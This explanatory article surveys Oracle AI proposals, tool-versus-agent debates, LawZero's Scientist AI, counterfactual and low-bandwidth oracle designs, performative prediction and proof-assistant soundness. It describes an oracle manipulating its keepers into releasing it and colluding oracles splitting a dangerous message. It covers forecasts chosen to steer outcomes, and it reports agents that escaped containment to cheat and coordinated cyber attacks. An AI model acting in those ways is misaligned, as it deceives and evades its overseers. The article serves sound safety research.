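# Oracle AI and the soundness of its mathematical tools

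## What is an Oracle AI, and why was it proposed?

An Oracle AI is a proposed superintelligent system that could affect the world only by answering questions. "Superintelligent" here means having abilities that vastly exceed those of humans. Nobody has built an Oracle AI. The proposal comes from AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI from doing harm. Its appeal is that a person would decide what, if anything, to do with each answer.

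The standard treatment, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, *Minds and Machines*, 2012), defines an Oracle AI as one that takes no action in the world apart from answering questions. It concludes that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. The idea dates back to at least December 2005, when a mailing list participant suggested that careful researchers working in secret could use an oracle to lower the risk of a larger AI project. In a reply headed "Re: Passive AI", someone asked who should choose what to ask the oracle, and pointed out that much the same question applies to any first powerful AI, whoever builds it.

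The proposal stems from a worry that if a superintelligent system acts on its own, with goals that differ even somewhat from what people value, the results could be very bad. Researchers call the task of getting the goals right the value alignment problem. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay explain that some supporters of Oracle AI hope to get by for a while without solving this problem. They also connect the proposal to the software that mathematicians use for calculation and proof, arguing that flaws in this software could become weak points for a more capable system to exploit.

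### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, compared oracles with three other kinds of system. An oracle answers questions. It might answer only yes or no, or it might rank possible answers to an open question. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be long-term. A tool has no goals; it computes and displays a result, as a route planner does.

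Suppose a dam has begun to crack. If engineers consult an oracle AI, it describes a repair. A genie carries out the repair when they command it to, then waits. A sovereign with a standing objective to protect the valley may have drained the reservoir before anyone contacted it. A tool scores the possible repairs and displays the scores.

The boundaries between oracles, genies and sovereigns are not firm. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, Bostrom himself sees only a fine line between a genie and a sovereign. He also notes that a genie might describe what it is about to do before doing it, which would make it similar to an oracle, and that engineers who plan to confine a genie behind strong physical barriers might do better to ask it for blueprints. Each type could more or less imitate the others, so they differ in the control they give the people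 in charge rather than in what they could ultimately achieve. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, classes oracles as a kind of genie.

The guide suggests sorting the types on two scales instead, by how far a system pursues goals and how much say people keep over what it does. An oracle scores high on human oversight. Its place on the goal scale is not fixed, because Bostrom's definition covers both a tool without goals and a rational agent that has its own goals but can act only by answering questions. Much of the later disagreement about oracles is between people who have different kinds in mind.

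Restricting an AI to answering questions may make it easier to control, but it doesn't make it easier to build. A pocket calculator is already a superhuman oracle for arithmetic, but a system that can answer any question in ordinary language is much harder to build. Bostrom calls that problem "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general AI, and thinks that anyone who solved it could probably also build an AI with a decent grasp of human intentions.

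### The case for the restriction

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to the 2012 paper, describes a confined machine that has no physical manipulators and exchanges only text with people. The paper acknowledges that a clever enough system might persuade its keepers to release it, and that this could make the box seem pointless. It argues that an imperfect precaution is still worth taking. A machine with access to factories would have countless physical routes of escape, and a well-built box closes all of them, leaving only persuasion.

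An Oracle's answer also has no effect until a person reads it and acts on it, and that person can first test it, show it to other experts or reject it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen picks out from Bostrom's discussion the problems whose solutions are easy to check even when they are hard to find. For example, finding the prime factors of a very large number may take enormous effort, but multiplying the proposed factors together to check them takes almost none. An economic policy whose effects unfold over thirty years can't be checked this way, so the person may do little more than approve it.

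The most distinctive argument for an oracle is that its builders would need to specify less of what they value. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* imagines libertarians, communists, Kantians and environmental campaigners each trying to build an AI that acts on its own and that they would regard as safe. Each group would have to put most of its own values into the machine, so the machines would differ as much as the groups do. If the same groups tried to build a safe oracle, they would all want a system that stays in its box and answers accurately. The paper roughly measures this difference using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest complete description of an object. A full account of a group's values is very long, and a specification for a truthful, confined machine should be much shorter. By this heuristic, a safe general AI is many orders of magnitude harder to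 specify than a safe oracle, though the paper adds that readers can accept the general point without taking the estimate too literally.

This simplification may be smaller than it appears. An accurate oracle must still select which of a thousand true facts belong in the answer to an open question, and choosing the ones that matter to the person asking takes some grasp of what people value. Neutrality also carries a risk, because an oracle that suits every group equally well also suits the worst of them. *Superintelligence 15* includes among Bostrom's points that people could misuse an oracle that works exactly as intended.

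According to Sarma and Hay, safety researchers have also argued that an oracle could help them solve the technical and conceptual problems of designing AI that acts independently. The restriction would then be a temporary stage that gives researchers more time and a very capable adviser. How much the oracle could help depends on how tightly its builders restrict it. Arbital describes the extreme case, a system that reports only whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. People might manage to build that safely, but according to the entry there is no apparent way to use it to save the world. Allowing a wider range of questions makes the oracle more useful but reintroduces the risks.

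### Would the restriction last?

The earliest objection was that the restriction describes only the machine's outward behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that to find one of the few good answers among a vast number of possible ones, the system must plan which information to gather and how to process it. That requires very powerful optimisation, meaning a search that steers towards rare outcomes, and Yudkowsky thought powerful optimisation was dangerous to be near, whatever its purpose. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 15*, he says people miss this because answering feels effortless. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't feel that they are pursuing a goal, though the answer depends on a highly organised brain and a carefully made instrument.

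Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the Institute had overlooked a simpler option. Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) took Google Maps as its model. The program considers many routes, gives each a score and displays the best. It has no quantity in the world that it is trying to drive upwards, so it has no reason to trick the driver. Karnofsky generalised this into two sets of instructions:

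- A tool first calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. It then summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way and which other actions score well.
- An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out A.

Karnofsky believed that in nearly all modern software, programmers could separate the calculation from what follows it, and so could choose to build a tool. A tool might still misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but users would have no reason to expect deliberate deception. He distinguished tools, which in his view have no wishes, from Oracle AI as the Institute's circle discussed it, which to him meant either a hostile agent in a box or an agent carefully designed to want to be helpful.

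Karnofsky also answered objections in advance. One was that the tool would need to gather data. He replied that it would treat D as fixed, and if more data would improve the result, it would report this and leave the decision to a person. Another was that improving its own code would turn the tool into an agent. He replied that it could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and end as a better tool. He did not deny that somebody might build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals, but argued that such a person would be unlikely to apply a theory of safe goals either, so security measures would be needed instead.

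Yudkowsky replied the same year. On the evidence, he argued that people notice the programs that make suggestions, but most code acts without showing anyone a suggestion. A computer reallocates its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mixture without displaying a message. On the display step, he argued that finding a route on a map is a solved kind of search, but a system able to produce plans beyond human invention would have to do original research, write new programs, and then explain the result. If it reports that a certain DNA sequence yields a protein that cures cancer, and its users ask why, they may be unable to confirm any explanation it gives. Its designers could reward it for explanations that people find understandable or pleasing, but each such reward creates pressure towards something other than the truth. In Yudkowsky's view, nobody had yet turned "just make suggestions" into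 a specification. He did not rule out a powerful oracle that never rewrites itself, but he thought it unlikely and believed it would remove only one part of the difficulty.

Yudkowsky's argument about the display step is more convincing than Karnofsky's. A driver knows what roads are, so a line on a map is an adequate summary. For a plan that no human could have devised, the program has to select among countless true summaries, and whatever rule it uses starts to act as a goal. Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents fits the software he was describing, but it fits less well as plans become harder for the reader to understand. Bostrom added that an explicitly agent-like structure can make a superintelligence more predictable and transparent. Its designers would at least have had to write down its goal. The short post *Tools want to become agents* points out that if someone asks a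 tool for the best plan using all available resources, those resources include the AI itself, and the best plan may well be to use it as an agent.

Gwern Branwen asks in an essay whether anyone would stay content with a tool, rather than whether one is possible. Part of the argument is economic and rests on Amdahl's law, which limits how much speeding up one stage can speed up a whole process. If human review takes a fraction *h* of the total time, no improvement in the software can make the process more than 1/*h* times faster. For example, if a human overseer accounts for half of a trading program's delay, better software can at most double its speed. As the software improves, the human becomes the bottleneck, and later may become the main source of errors. Branwen points to "advanced chess", in which people played with computer help. Over the years, the human partner went from choosing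 most of the moves to preparing openings, and some games were decided by a slip of the mouse.

In the other part of the argument, Branwen argues that agents will also think better than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute, which experiment to run and when to consult an outside source. The essay offers a small proof. An agent that only communicates is a tool, so the best agent can match any tool where action is useless and beat it where action helps, given enough data to learn which case it is in. This argument is stronger against Karnofsky's tool than against an oracle in the sense of the 2012 paper. Many of the "actions" on Branwen's list, such as attending to one part of an input or spending longer on a hard problem, take place inside the machine, and a system could do all of these and still affect the world only through its answers. An oracle would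 forgo experiments and direct use of outside resources. Branwen accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

Events so far have supported Branwen's argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, collects statements from that year in which OpenAI, Microsoft and Google presented agents as the next stage of their business. The leading systems of 2026 are agents in everyday use, which operate software and carry out long tasks without people approving each step. This has led to some serious incidents. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, written in September 2026 by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, describes agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned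 tasks while trying to avoid detection. It also describes agents that had coordinated towards goals nobody had given them, including launching cyber attacks. Because the market favours agents, anyone who wants an Oracle AI will have to build one deliberately.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which its developers would train explicitly to be non-agentic. They acknowledge that the idea descends from the oracle proposals and concede an old weakness of those proposals. Because answers change what people do, even a question-answering system may count as an agent that acts on its surroundings indirectly, which would be a concern if it had goals in the world. An honest predictor can also alter what it predicts, as when a public forecast of a bank run starts one. Researchers call this effect performative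 prediction.

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop the system. The organisation started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Fortin's *ALL IN 2026* (2026) reports that the governments of Canada and Germany committed up to $300 million more in September 2026.

The design has since become more specific. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into affordances (the means a system has of acting), goal-directedness and intelligence. Each is a matter of degree, and they aim to limit the first two while pursuing the third. In their design, a generator proposes ideas and a neutral estimator judges them. Developers train today's assistants to please, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that this teaches a model to consider the effects of its own words, which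 leads to flattery and unintended goals. The Predictor, the central component of Scientist AI, is instead trained only for accuracy. Its training data also distinguish facts from people's assertions of them. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's statement that its product is safe goes into the data as evidence that the company said so, and the Predictor must judge separately whether the product is safe.

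A formal argument followed in June 2026 in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which considers a Predictor whose training pushes it towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities a reasoner should hold after considering all the evidence. To be dangerous, such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm across many different questions in a coordinated way. The paper argues that such coordinated underestimates are rare among the states from which training starts and that training does not directly reward them. Given those assumptions, it proves that training has only a small probability of producing a Predictor whose guarded use would carry more than a chosen level of residual harm. The paper argues that dangerous Predictors are rare but does not prove it, so a sceptic about Scientist AI would do best to question that assumption first.

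LawZero acknowledges that its argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or the safety of larger agentic systems that developers might build on top of the Predictor. The last gap matters in practice because LawZero is currently researching agentic extensions, and one of the main uses it foresees for Scientist AI is as a guardrail for other systems. In that role, the Predictor would be part of a larger system and answer questions from another machine. For example, if an agent proposed installing a software patch, the Predictor would estimate what might go wrong before the patch was installed.

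### Math oracles, and the software behind them

Sarma and Hay use "oracle" in two senses. They reserve the capitalised "Oracle AI" for a superintelligent system that only answers questions, and use "domain-specific oracle" for a component that a larger AI system queries within one field. Such a component need not be intelligent in any interesting sense. When the field is mathematics, it is called a math oracle, and people can query it as well as machines. An Oracle AI could consult a math oracle while preparing an answer. Two kinds of existing software serve as math oracles today.

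A computer algebra system is software that computes with symbolic expressions. It can solve an equation for an unknown or find the integral of a formula and return another formula, whereas a pocket calculator only turns numbers into numbers. Sarma and Hay compare it to a collection of methods for doing what a theoretical physicist might work out with pencil and paper. Some of the first systems came from physics, including Schoonschip, which Martinus Veltman wrote for calculations in quantum field theory. Mathematica is a well-known later example. The user types an expression, and the program evaluates it and prints the result, usually without explaining why the result is correct.

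A proof assistant is software that checks mathematical proofs step by step. People or AI systems write the statements and proofs in a formal language. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are widely used examples. A computer algebra system gives a specific answer to a specific problem, while a proof assistant establishes that a general claim holds, for example that a formula is true of every whole number or that a piece of software never divides by zero. Sarma and Hay regard the separation of the two as something of a historical accident, since the logicians who first set out to mechanise mathematics might have found it artificial. An algebra system makes hard calculations easy, while a proof assistant often makes a proof harder to write than it would be on paper, because even obvious steps must be justified.

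A modern proof assistant is a large program with an editor interface, automated search and long libraries of earlier results, any of which may contain errors. Many designers therefore have a small part of the program, the kernel, determine whether a proof is accepted. The kernel checks each step against the rules of the logic and rejects the proof if any step fails, whether the proof came from a professor or a faulty search routine.

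Users need the kernel to be sound, meaning that the system accepts only what follows from its axioms and rules. Rejecting a correct proof wastes someone's time. A soundness bug is more serious because it lets the system accept a false statement, which can then be used to prove other false statements.

The reason is the principle of explosion, an old result in logic that any statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose a system has accepted both a statement P and its negation, not-P, and let Q be any other statement. P makes "P or Q" true, since an "or" statement needs only one true side. But not-P rules out P, so Q must be true, whatever statement Q is.

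A single accepted falsehood lets a system prove any statement if the system can also prove the opposite of that falsehood, as it can for any simple false claim about numbers. For example, if a fault lets a proof assistant accept a proof that 0 equals 1, the result is a contradiction, because the ordinary rules of arithmetic prove that 0 and 1 are different. The proof assistant will then accept both a proof that 7 is prime and a proof that it is not, with every step following the rules. The damage spreads further than it does from a wrong entry in a printed table of integrals, which misleads only the people who look up that entry or build on it.

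## How can a system that only answers questions do harm?

People consult an oracle because they intend to act on its answers, and this can lead to harm in four ways. The oracle may choose answers for their effect on the person asking. A forecast may alter the event it describes. A true answer may be dangerous for anyone to have. And an answer may be a plan whose consequences the asker can't judge. Physically confining the oracle prevents none of these harms, because each comes through the answer itself.

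### Four routes from an answer to harm

A question-answering system could acquire a motive to manipulate people without anybody intending it. Suppose its designers reward it for every correct answer over its working life. It would receive more reward if people asked easier questions or gave it more computing power, and some answers would make this more likely than others. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from a deliberately pessimistic version of this problem. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it would get the highest possible reward by escaping, and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. An oracle that maximises reward then gives that answer, whatever the question was. They reason that a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones. They add that very weak manipulative oracles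 arguably exist already, in news programs that show readers stories confirming what they think.

A system needs no motive to change the thing it forecasts, an effect called performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the research, describes how automated credit scoring can lead customers to rearrange their finances until the model no longer works. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, since a public prediction could defeat itself. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that forecasts can influence events and still come true.

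Often several forecasts would each come true if announced, so a forecaster that aims for a high score has an incentive to favour one outcome over another. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes several ways this preference could arise without anyone intending it. A system might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Competition between companies might favour systems that score well, however they do it. Or a system might learn only from historical data and then generalise badly once its forecasts can affect events.

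A true answer can be dangerous even if the oracle has no motive to steer anyone. A correct list of the weak points in a power grid is as useful to an attacker as to the engineers who asked for it. Better incentives don't help here, because the oracle is already answering correctly, so a separate control has to limit which answers are released. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that a second copy of the system could judge whether revealing an answer would cause harm, without altering the answer. In the later version of that design, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of harm by more than a set factor compared with staying silent. People must still specify which harms the guardrail looks for.

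Plans whose effects take years to appear are harder to filter. If an oracle told farmers how to double their harvest with a soil treatment that left the land barren after eight years, the first few harvests would look like proof that the advice was good.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's two designs, the counterfactual oracle and the low-bandwidth oracle, mainly address manipulation, and one also addresses self-fulfilling forecasts.

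### The counterfactual oracle

If the operators always switched an oracle off before anybody read its answer, it would gain nothing by manipulating the reader. It would also have no reason to answer well. The counterfactual oracle avoids this by separating the answers that people read from the answers that earn reward:

1. Someone asks about a measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer, o.
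2. With some small probability, an "erasure" happens. No person ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits, records the true value of F and rewards the oracle according to its accuracy.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down at once. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is therefore

R = I × S(F, o)

where I equals 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a formula whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports the true expected value of F. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a general recipe for such rules. For any smooth function g whose graph curves upwards,

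S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o)

where g′(o) is the slope of the graph at o. To see why this rewards honesty, let m be the expected value of F. The expected score is then the height, at m, of the straight line that touches the graph at o. A line that touches an upward curve lies below it everywhere else, so the forecaster does best by setting o equal to m. If g(o) is o², the rule amounts to −(F − o)², a penalty equal to the squared error, plus a term that the oracle can't affect.

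In an erased case nobody reads o, so o can't influence F. The best answer is

o = E(F | erasure)

which is the value to expect if nobody ever sees the answer. An answer that persuaded someone to release the oracle would earn nothing, because it could work only in the cases where the reward is zero.

The design thus removes the incentive to affect the world through a reader. It assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scoring system or influence whether an erasure happens, and that nothing after the shutdown counts towards its reward. The operators would also have to leave the question unanswered after an erasure. If they put it to a second oracle, the first may foresee this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

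Answers can be any length. The operators can ask many questions at once and add up the scores, provided one erasure covers them all. But each question must have an answer that a machine can score without help. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, the oracle has an incentive to answer well only if someone tests the treatment whenever an erasure happens. This method therefore works poorly for open-ended advice. Scoring a plan by its results would mean carrying out a plan that nobody had read, and the oracle would again be acting on the world.

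The design also does badly on questions where publishing the answer changes the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was erased before anyone saw it, the company earned its basic profit. If the prediction became public, the company earned 70% of its basic profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company with a basic profit of 6, a public prediction of 6 led to an actual profit of 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on the erased predictions but stayed well above zero on the public ones, because it had learned to predict what companies would earn if nobody saw its predictions.

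Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who reads the oracle's reply already knows that the premise "nobody reads this" is false, so the oracle has described the wrong world. The objection is fair for anyone who wants to know what will actually happen, but it doesn't affect the argument that the oracle has no reason to manipulate. Sometimes a description of the world in which nobody reads the reply is also the useful one, for instance when an official wants to know how a bank would fare if nobody commented on it.

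Training a system to answer hypothetical questions directly, without real erasures, creates a related problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that if the hypothetical contradicts what the system has learned about the world, any probability could look valid, because the system would be reasoning from a premise it treats as impossible.

### A bank run under two scoring rules

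The numbers in this example are illustrative. A newspaper asks an oracle how likely a certain bank is to suffer a run, and prints the reply. Readers who see a high figure withdraw their money. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe the reaction with a formula. If the newspaper prints the probability p, the actual probability of a run becomes

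f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Three published forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, match the resulting probability of a run. These are the fixed points of f, the values that f leaves unchanged. Suppose also that the probability of a run would be 20% if no forecast were published.

Under ordinary scoring, the oracle pays a penalty equal to the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't. The expected penalty is

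(p − f(p))² + f(p) × (1 − f(p))

The left-hand part measures how wrong the forecast is, and the right-hand part measures how unpredictable the event is. The right-hand part shrinks as the event's probability approaches 0% or 100%. The counterfactual rule uses the same penalty but applies it only after an erasure, when the probability of a run stays at 20% whatever the oracle said.

| Forecast | Chance of a run if printed | Expected penalty, ordinary scoring | Expected penalty after an erasure |
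|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 | 0.170 |
| 20% | 15.8% | 0.135 | 0.160 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 | 0.320 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 | 0.650 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 | 0.800 |

Under ordinary scoring, the oracle minimizes its expected penalty by forecasting a 100% chance of a bank run. Publishing that forecast very probably causes one. The oracle chooses it because an almost certain run is easier to predict than one that might go either way, not out of hostility to the bank. The forecast is slightly too high, since the true chance after publication is 94.6%, but this error adds less to the expected penalty than the greater predictability removes.

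Under the counterfactual rule, the best forecast is 20%. If erasures happen once in every hundred questions, the expected penalties are a hundredth of those in the last column, so their order stays the same. The newspaper prints 20%, readers relax a little, and the probability of a run falls to 15.8%. The printed figure is about four points too high, and the bank probably survives.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

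In the low-bandwidth design, people read the answer that earns the reward, but the oracle must choose it from a fixed list. The designers put an answer on the list only if they are confident that it couldn't lead to the oracle's release. One way to build the list is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. In the extreme case, the list contains just "yes" and "no".

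The oracle's reward, R(o), depends on the answer it picks and on what happens afterwards. Suppose L is a list of companies and the question is which one's shares will do best next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the chosen company's place in the final ranking. The best performer earns the oracle a reward of 1 and the worst earns it 0.

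An oracle of this kind might still get more reward by escaping, but no permitted answer would let it escape, so it gains nothing by looking for a manipulative one. This assumes that the designers have judged every item on the list correctly. It also assumes that the reward is episodic, meaning that the oracle tries to do well only on the current question. Otherwise it might give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous in combination.

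A low-bandwidth oracle cannot give long replies, such as explanations, designs or proofs, but it can take on questions whose answers no machine could score. If a funder wants to know which of several research projects to support, it can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The funder can judge this entirely subjectively. This method gives some protection against bad plans, but only against faults that show up before the funder compares the projects.

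The list does not protect against self-fulfilling answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle speaks. If ∅ stands for a blank answer, and "argmax" means the choice that gives the highest value, the condition is

argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′))

where o′ ranges over the list. The bank example fails this test. Let the permitted answers be "run", "no run" and a blank, and suppose that readers treat "run" as a forecast of 100% and "no run" as a forecast of 0%. After a blank, the probability of a run is 20%, so "no run" is the better prediction. But if the newspaper prints "no run", the formula gives an 8.1% chance of a run, and the oracle is right 91.9% of the time. If it prints "run", the oracle is right 94.6% of the time. An oracle that earns its reward by being right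 will choose "run", and a single word from a list of harmless-looking words has broken the bank.

### Can yes-or-no answers add up to a plan?

Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 different messages, and a few thousand can spell out a short computer program. According to an informal argument against oracles, any plan with a finite number of steps can likewise be written as a string of ones and zeros. An oracle could answer correctly until people trusted it, then choose answers so that people who acted on them carried out the plan piece by piece. Those people can't plan as far ahead as the oracle, so they might never notice.

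A malicious user could extract a dangerous program from an oracle by asking for one digit at a time. Restricting the oracle to yes-or-no answers would only slow them down, so it gives little protection against misuse unless the operators also limit who can ask questions and how often.

The argument shows that the answers could carry a plan, but to manipulate people the oracle also needs freedom to choose its answers. If people can check an answer, the oracle may lose their trust by giving a false one. It can choose freely only when nobody will find out, or when either answer would come true once given. It would have almost no such freedom if asked a thousand questions about whether particular numbers are prime, but might have plenty if the questions were about which companies to invest in.

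Other proposals limit how people question the oracle. People could fix every question in advance, so that no answer shapes the next question. They could also reset the oracle after each answer, or use several oracles that have no contact with one another. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate a weakness of using several oracles. Suppose that designers consider any message of up to five binary digits safe, but need an answer of ten digits. They ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. If nobody can verify the first half on its own, each oracle may supply half of a dangerous message, predicting that the other will do the same, and both gain if the message works. The safe procedure is to check and reward the first half, shut that oracle down, and only then start the second oracle. Declining to answer also conveys information, so if an oracle may decline, designers have to count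 silence as one of the permitted answers.

These precautions make the scenario much less likely but don't rule it out. The argument still implies a limit on how many unchecked answers people can safely accept, and nobody knows how to calculate it for a system far more capable than themselves.

### Can better scoring remove the incentive?

Since 2017, most of the technical work has gone into forecasts that influence their outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that the bank example is typical. Whichever strictly proper scoring rule the designers choose, in some situations the best-scoring forecast isn't a fixed point, even when exactly one exists. Under fairly mild assumptions about how events respond to forecasts, a forecast that avoids the extremes of 0 and 1 is almost never both accurate and optimal. For events with two outcomes, designers can make the error as small as they like, but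 only with rules that reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others. With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small in general.

They also describe training methods that avoid the problem. In one, the system repeatedly adjusts its forecast to match what happened after the previous forecast, taking those results as given. Under suitable conditions the forecasts settle on a fixed point, which depends on the starting point and isn't chosen by the oracle or anyone else. In the bank example, a forecast that started at 20% would fall to 10%, and one that started at 70% would rise to 90%.

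Accuracy may also be too weak a goal. Perdomo proved that a forecaster can always learn efficiently to make well-calibrated predictions, however events respond to them. When predictions are well calibrated, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. But Perdomo also constructed cases in which such predictions explain none of the variation in outcomes, even though other predictions would have made the outcomes much easier to forecast.

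Another approach is to ask the system for a forecast under each possible response. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, consider a government that imposes distancing only if many Covid-19 cases are forecast. A forecast of many cases leads to distancing, which prevents them, and a forecast of few cases leads to no distancing, which allows many, so neither forecast can be right. A conditional forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it can be right, because announcing it doesn't change what would happen under either response.

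Conditional forecasts bring back manipulation in another form. Suppose that a good result has a 50% chance under policy A and a 25% chance under policy B, and that the government adopts whichever policy has the better forecast. If the oracle reports these chances accurately, the government chooses A and the oracle's expected penalty is 0.25, because A's result is highly unpredictable. If it instead gives A a 20% chance, the government chooses B and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19. The false forecast goes undetected because nobody tries A. Boeken and colleagues prove that conventional scoring rules can't prevent such behaviour in general. One of their remedies is to score only the forecast's error by subtracting the part of the penalty that comes from unpredictability. The scorer has to estimate that part from repeated outcomes, which a one-off event doesn't provide.

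Hudson proposes making two or more oracles compete. Each oracle's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Steering people towards a more predictable policy would help its rivals just as much, so an oracle gains nothing by doing it. Hudson proves that, with a suitable rule for choosing between policies, the oracles report honestly on the best policy and the decision-maker chooses it in every stable outcome. In a small simulated environment with eight actions, systems trained this way became more accurate about all the actions, while systems trained without competition became accurate about the chosen action and worse about the rest.

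The proof assumes that all the oracles know the same true probabilities, and Hudson leaves relaxing this assumption to later work. It also assumes that the oracles care only about their scores. Armstrong and O'Rourke's colluding oracles would both gain from being released, and competing on accuracy does not give them opposing interests in release.

Even a score that measures only error leaves a choice. In the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all get a perfect score, and the oracle could pick any of them. Heitzig regards this freedom as the real danger and proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities selected by a rule fixed in advance. If C is the set and f(C′) is the probability that would result from announcing C′, the oracle must report the smallest C for which

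{f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C} = C

However readers narrow down the oracle's answer, the result stays inside it, and everything in the answer could result from some such reading. A theorem about ordered sets guarantees that a smallest solution exists. If the oracle may report only intervals, and a range never provokes a reaction outside the reactions to its individual values, its answer for the bank would run from 10% to 20%, which leaves out the possible panic at 90%. Heitzig's alternative rule includes every fixed point and would give 10% to 90%, which favors none of them but is of little use to a depositor. Both rules also require good estimates of how people would react to announcements that nobody ever makes.

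The Scientist AI project instead has separate software choose the forecast. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the Predictor estimates what would follow from announcing each possible forecast, and the software picks one according to written criteria that outsiders can audit. The criteria could include a preference for the less harmful outcome, which would favour 10% over 90% for the bank. The results of published forecasts don't feed back into the training of the Predictor that made them. This seems the most practical of the proposals, because someone has to choose between the outcomes and here people can inspect how that choice is made. But it depends on the Predictor's estimates being right.

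### Honest answers can still be wrong

All of these designs work by shaping an oracle's incentives. A counterfactual oracle with no incentive to mislead will still give a wrong answer if its data is poor or its reasoning is flawed, and the reader has no way to tell. It is rewarded for accuracy in erased cases, and that accuracy is some evidence that it is reliable on similar questions but very little evidence about one unusual question. A low-bandwidth oracle gives the reader even less to check, since its "yes" comes without reasons.

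The rewards also depend on someone or something finding out the truth. Waiting three months is enough to score a forecast of a share price three months ahead, but a mathematical conjecture has no known date by which it will be settled. Someone who asks whether a conjecture is true therefore needs something they can check themselves, such as a proof, and not just a well-motivated "yes".

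## Can a proof make an answer trustworthy when its author is not?

Suppose a stranger known for lying says that 8051 is 83 × 97. One multiplication shows whether the claim is true, whatever the stranger's motives. Finding the factors takes longer, since someone who tries the primes in order will fail 22 times before reaching 83.

The difference grows quickly with the size of the numbers. If the factors have twice as many digits, long multiplication takes about four times as much work, but the number of candidates to try one by one is roughly squared.

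Computer scientists would call the pair 83 and 97 a certificate, meaning data that comes with an answer and lets someone else check it without trusting its author. This certificate proves that 8051 isn't prime, but it doesn't prove that 83 is.

### Certificates for harder claims

A prime has no factors to display, so its certificate has to show that something doesn't exist. For 83, the certificate can consist of the number 2 and the factorisation 82 = 2 × 41, where 82 is one less than 83. The checker divides three powers of 2 by 83 and looks at the remainders:

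- 2⁸² leaves 1.
- 2⁴¹ leaves 82.
- 2² leaves 4.

The first power of 2 to leave a remainder of 1 on division by 83 must have an exponent that divides 82. If that exponent were smaller than 82, it would also divide 41 or 2, and then 2⁴¹ or 2² would leave 1. Neither does, so the powers of 2 leave 82 different remainders before returning to 1, and these must be all the numbers from 1 to 82. None of them can share a factor greater than 1 with 83, because every later remainder would then share it too, and none could be 1. So 83 is prime.

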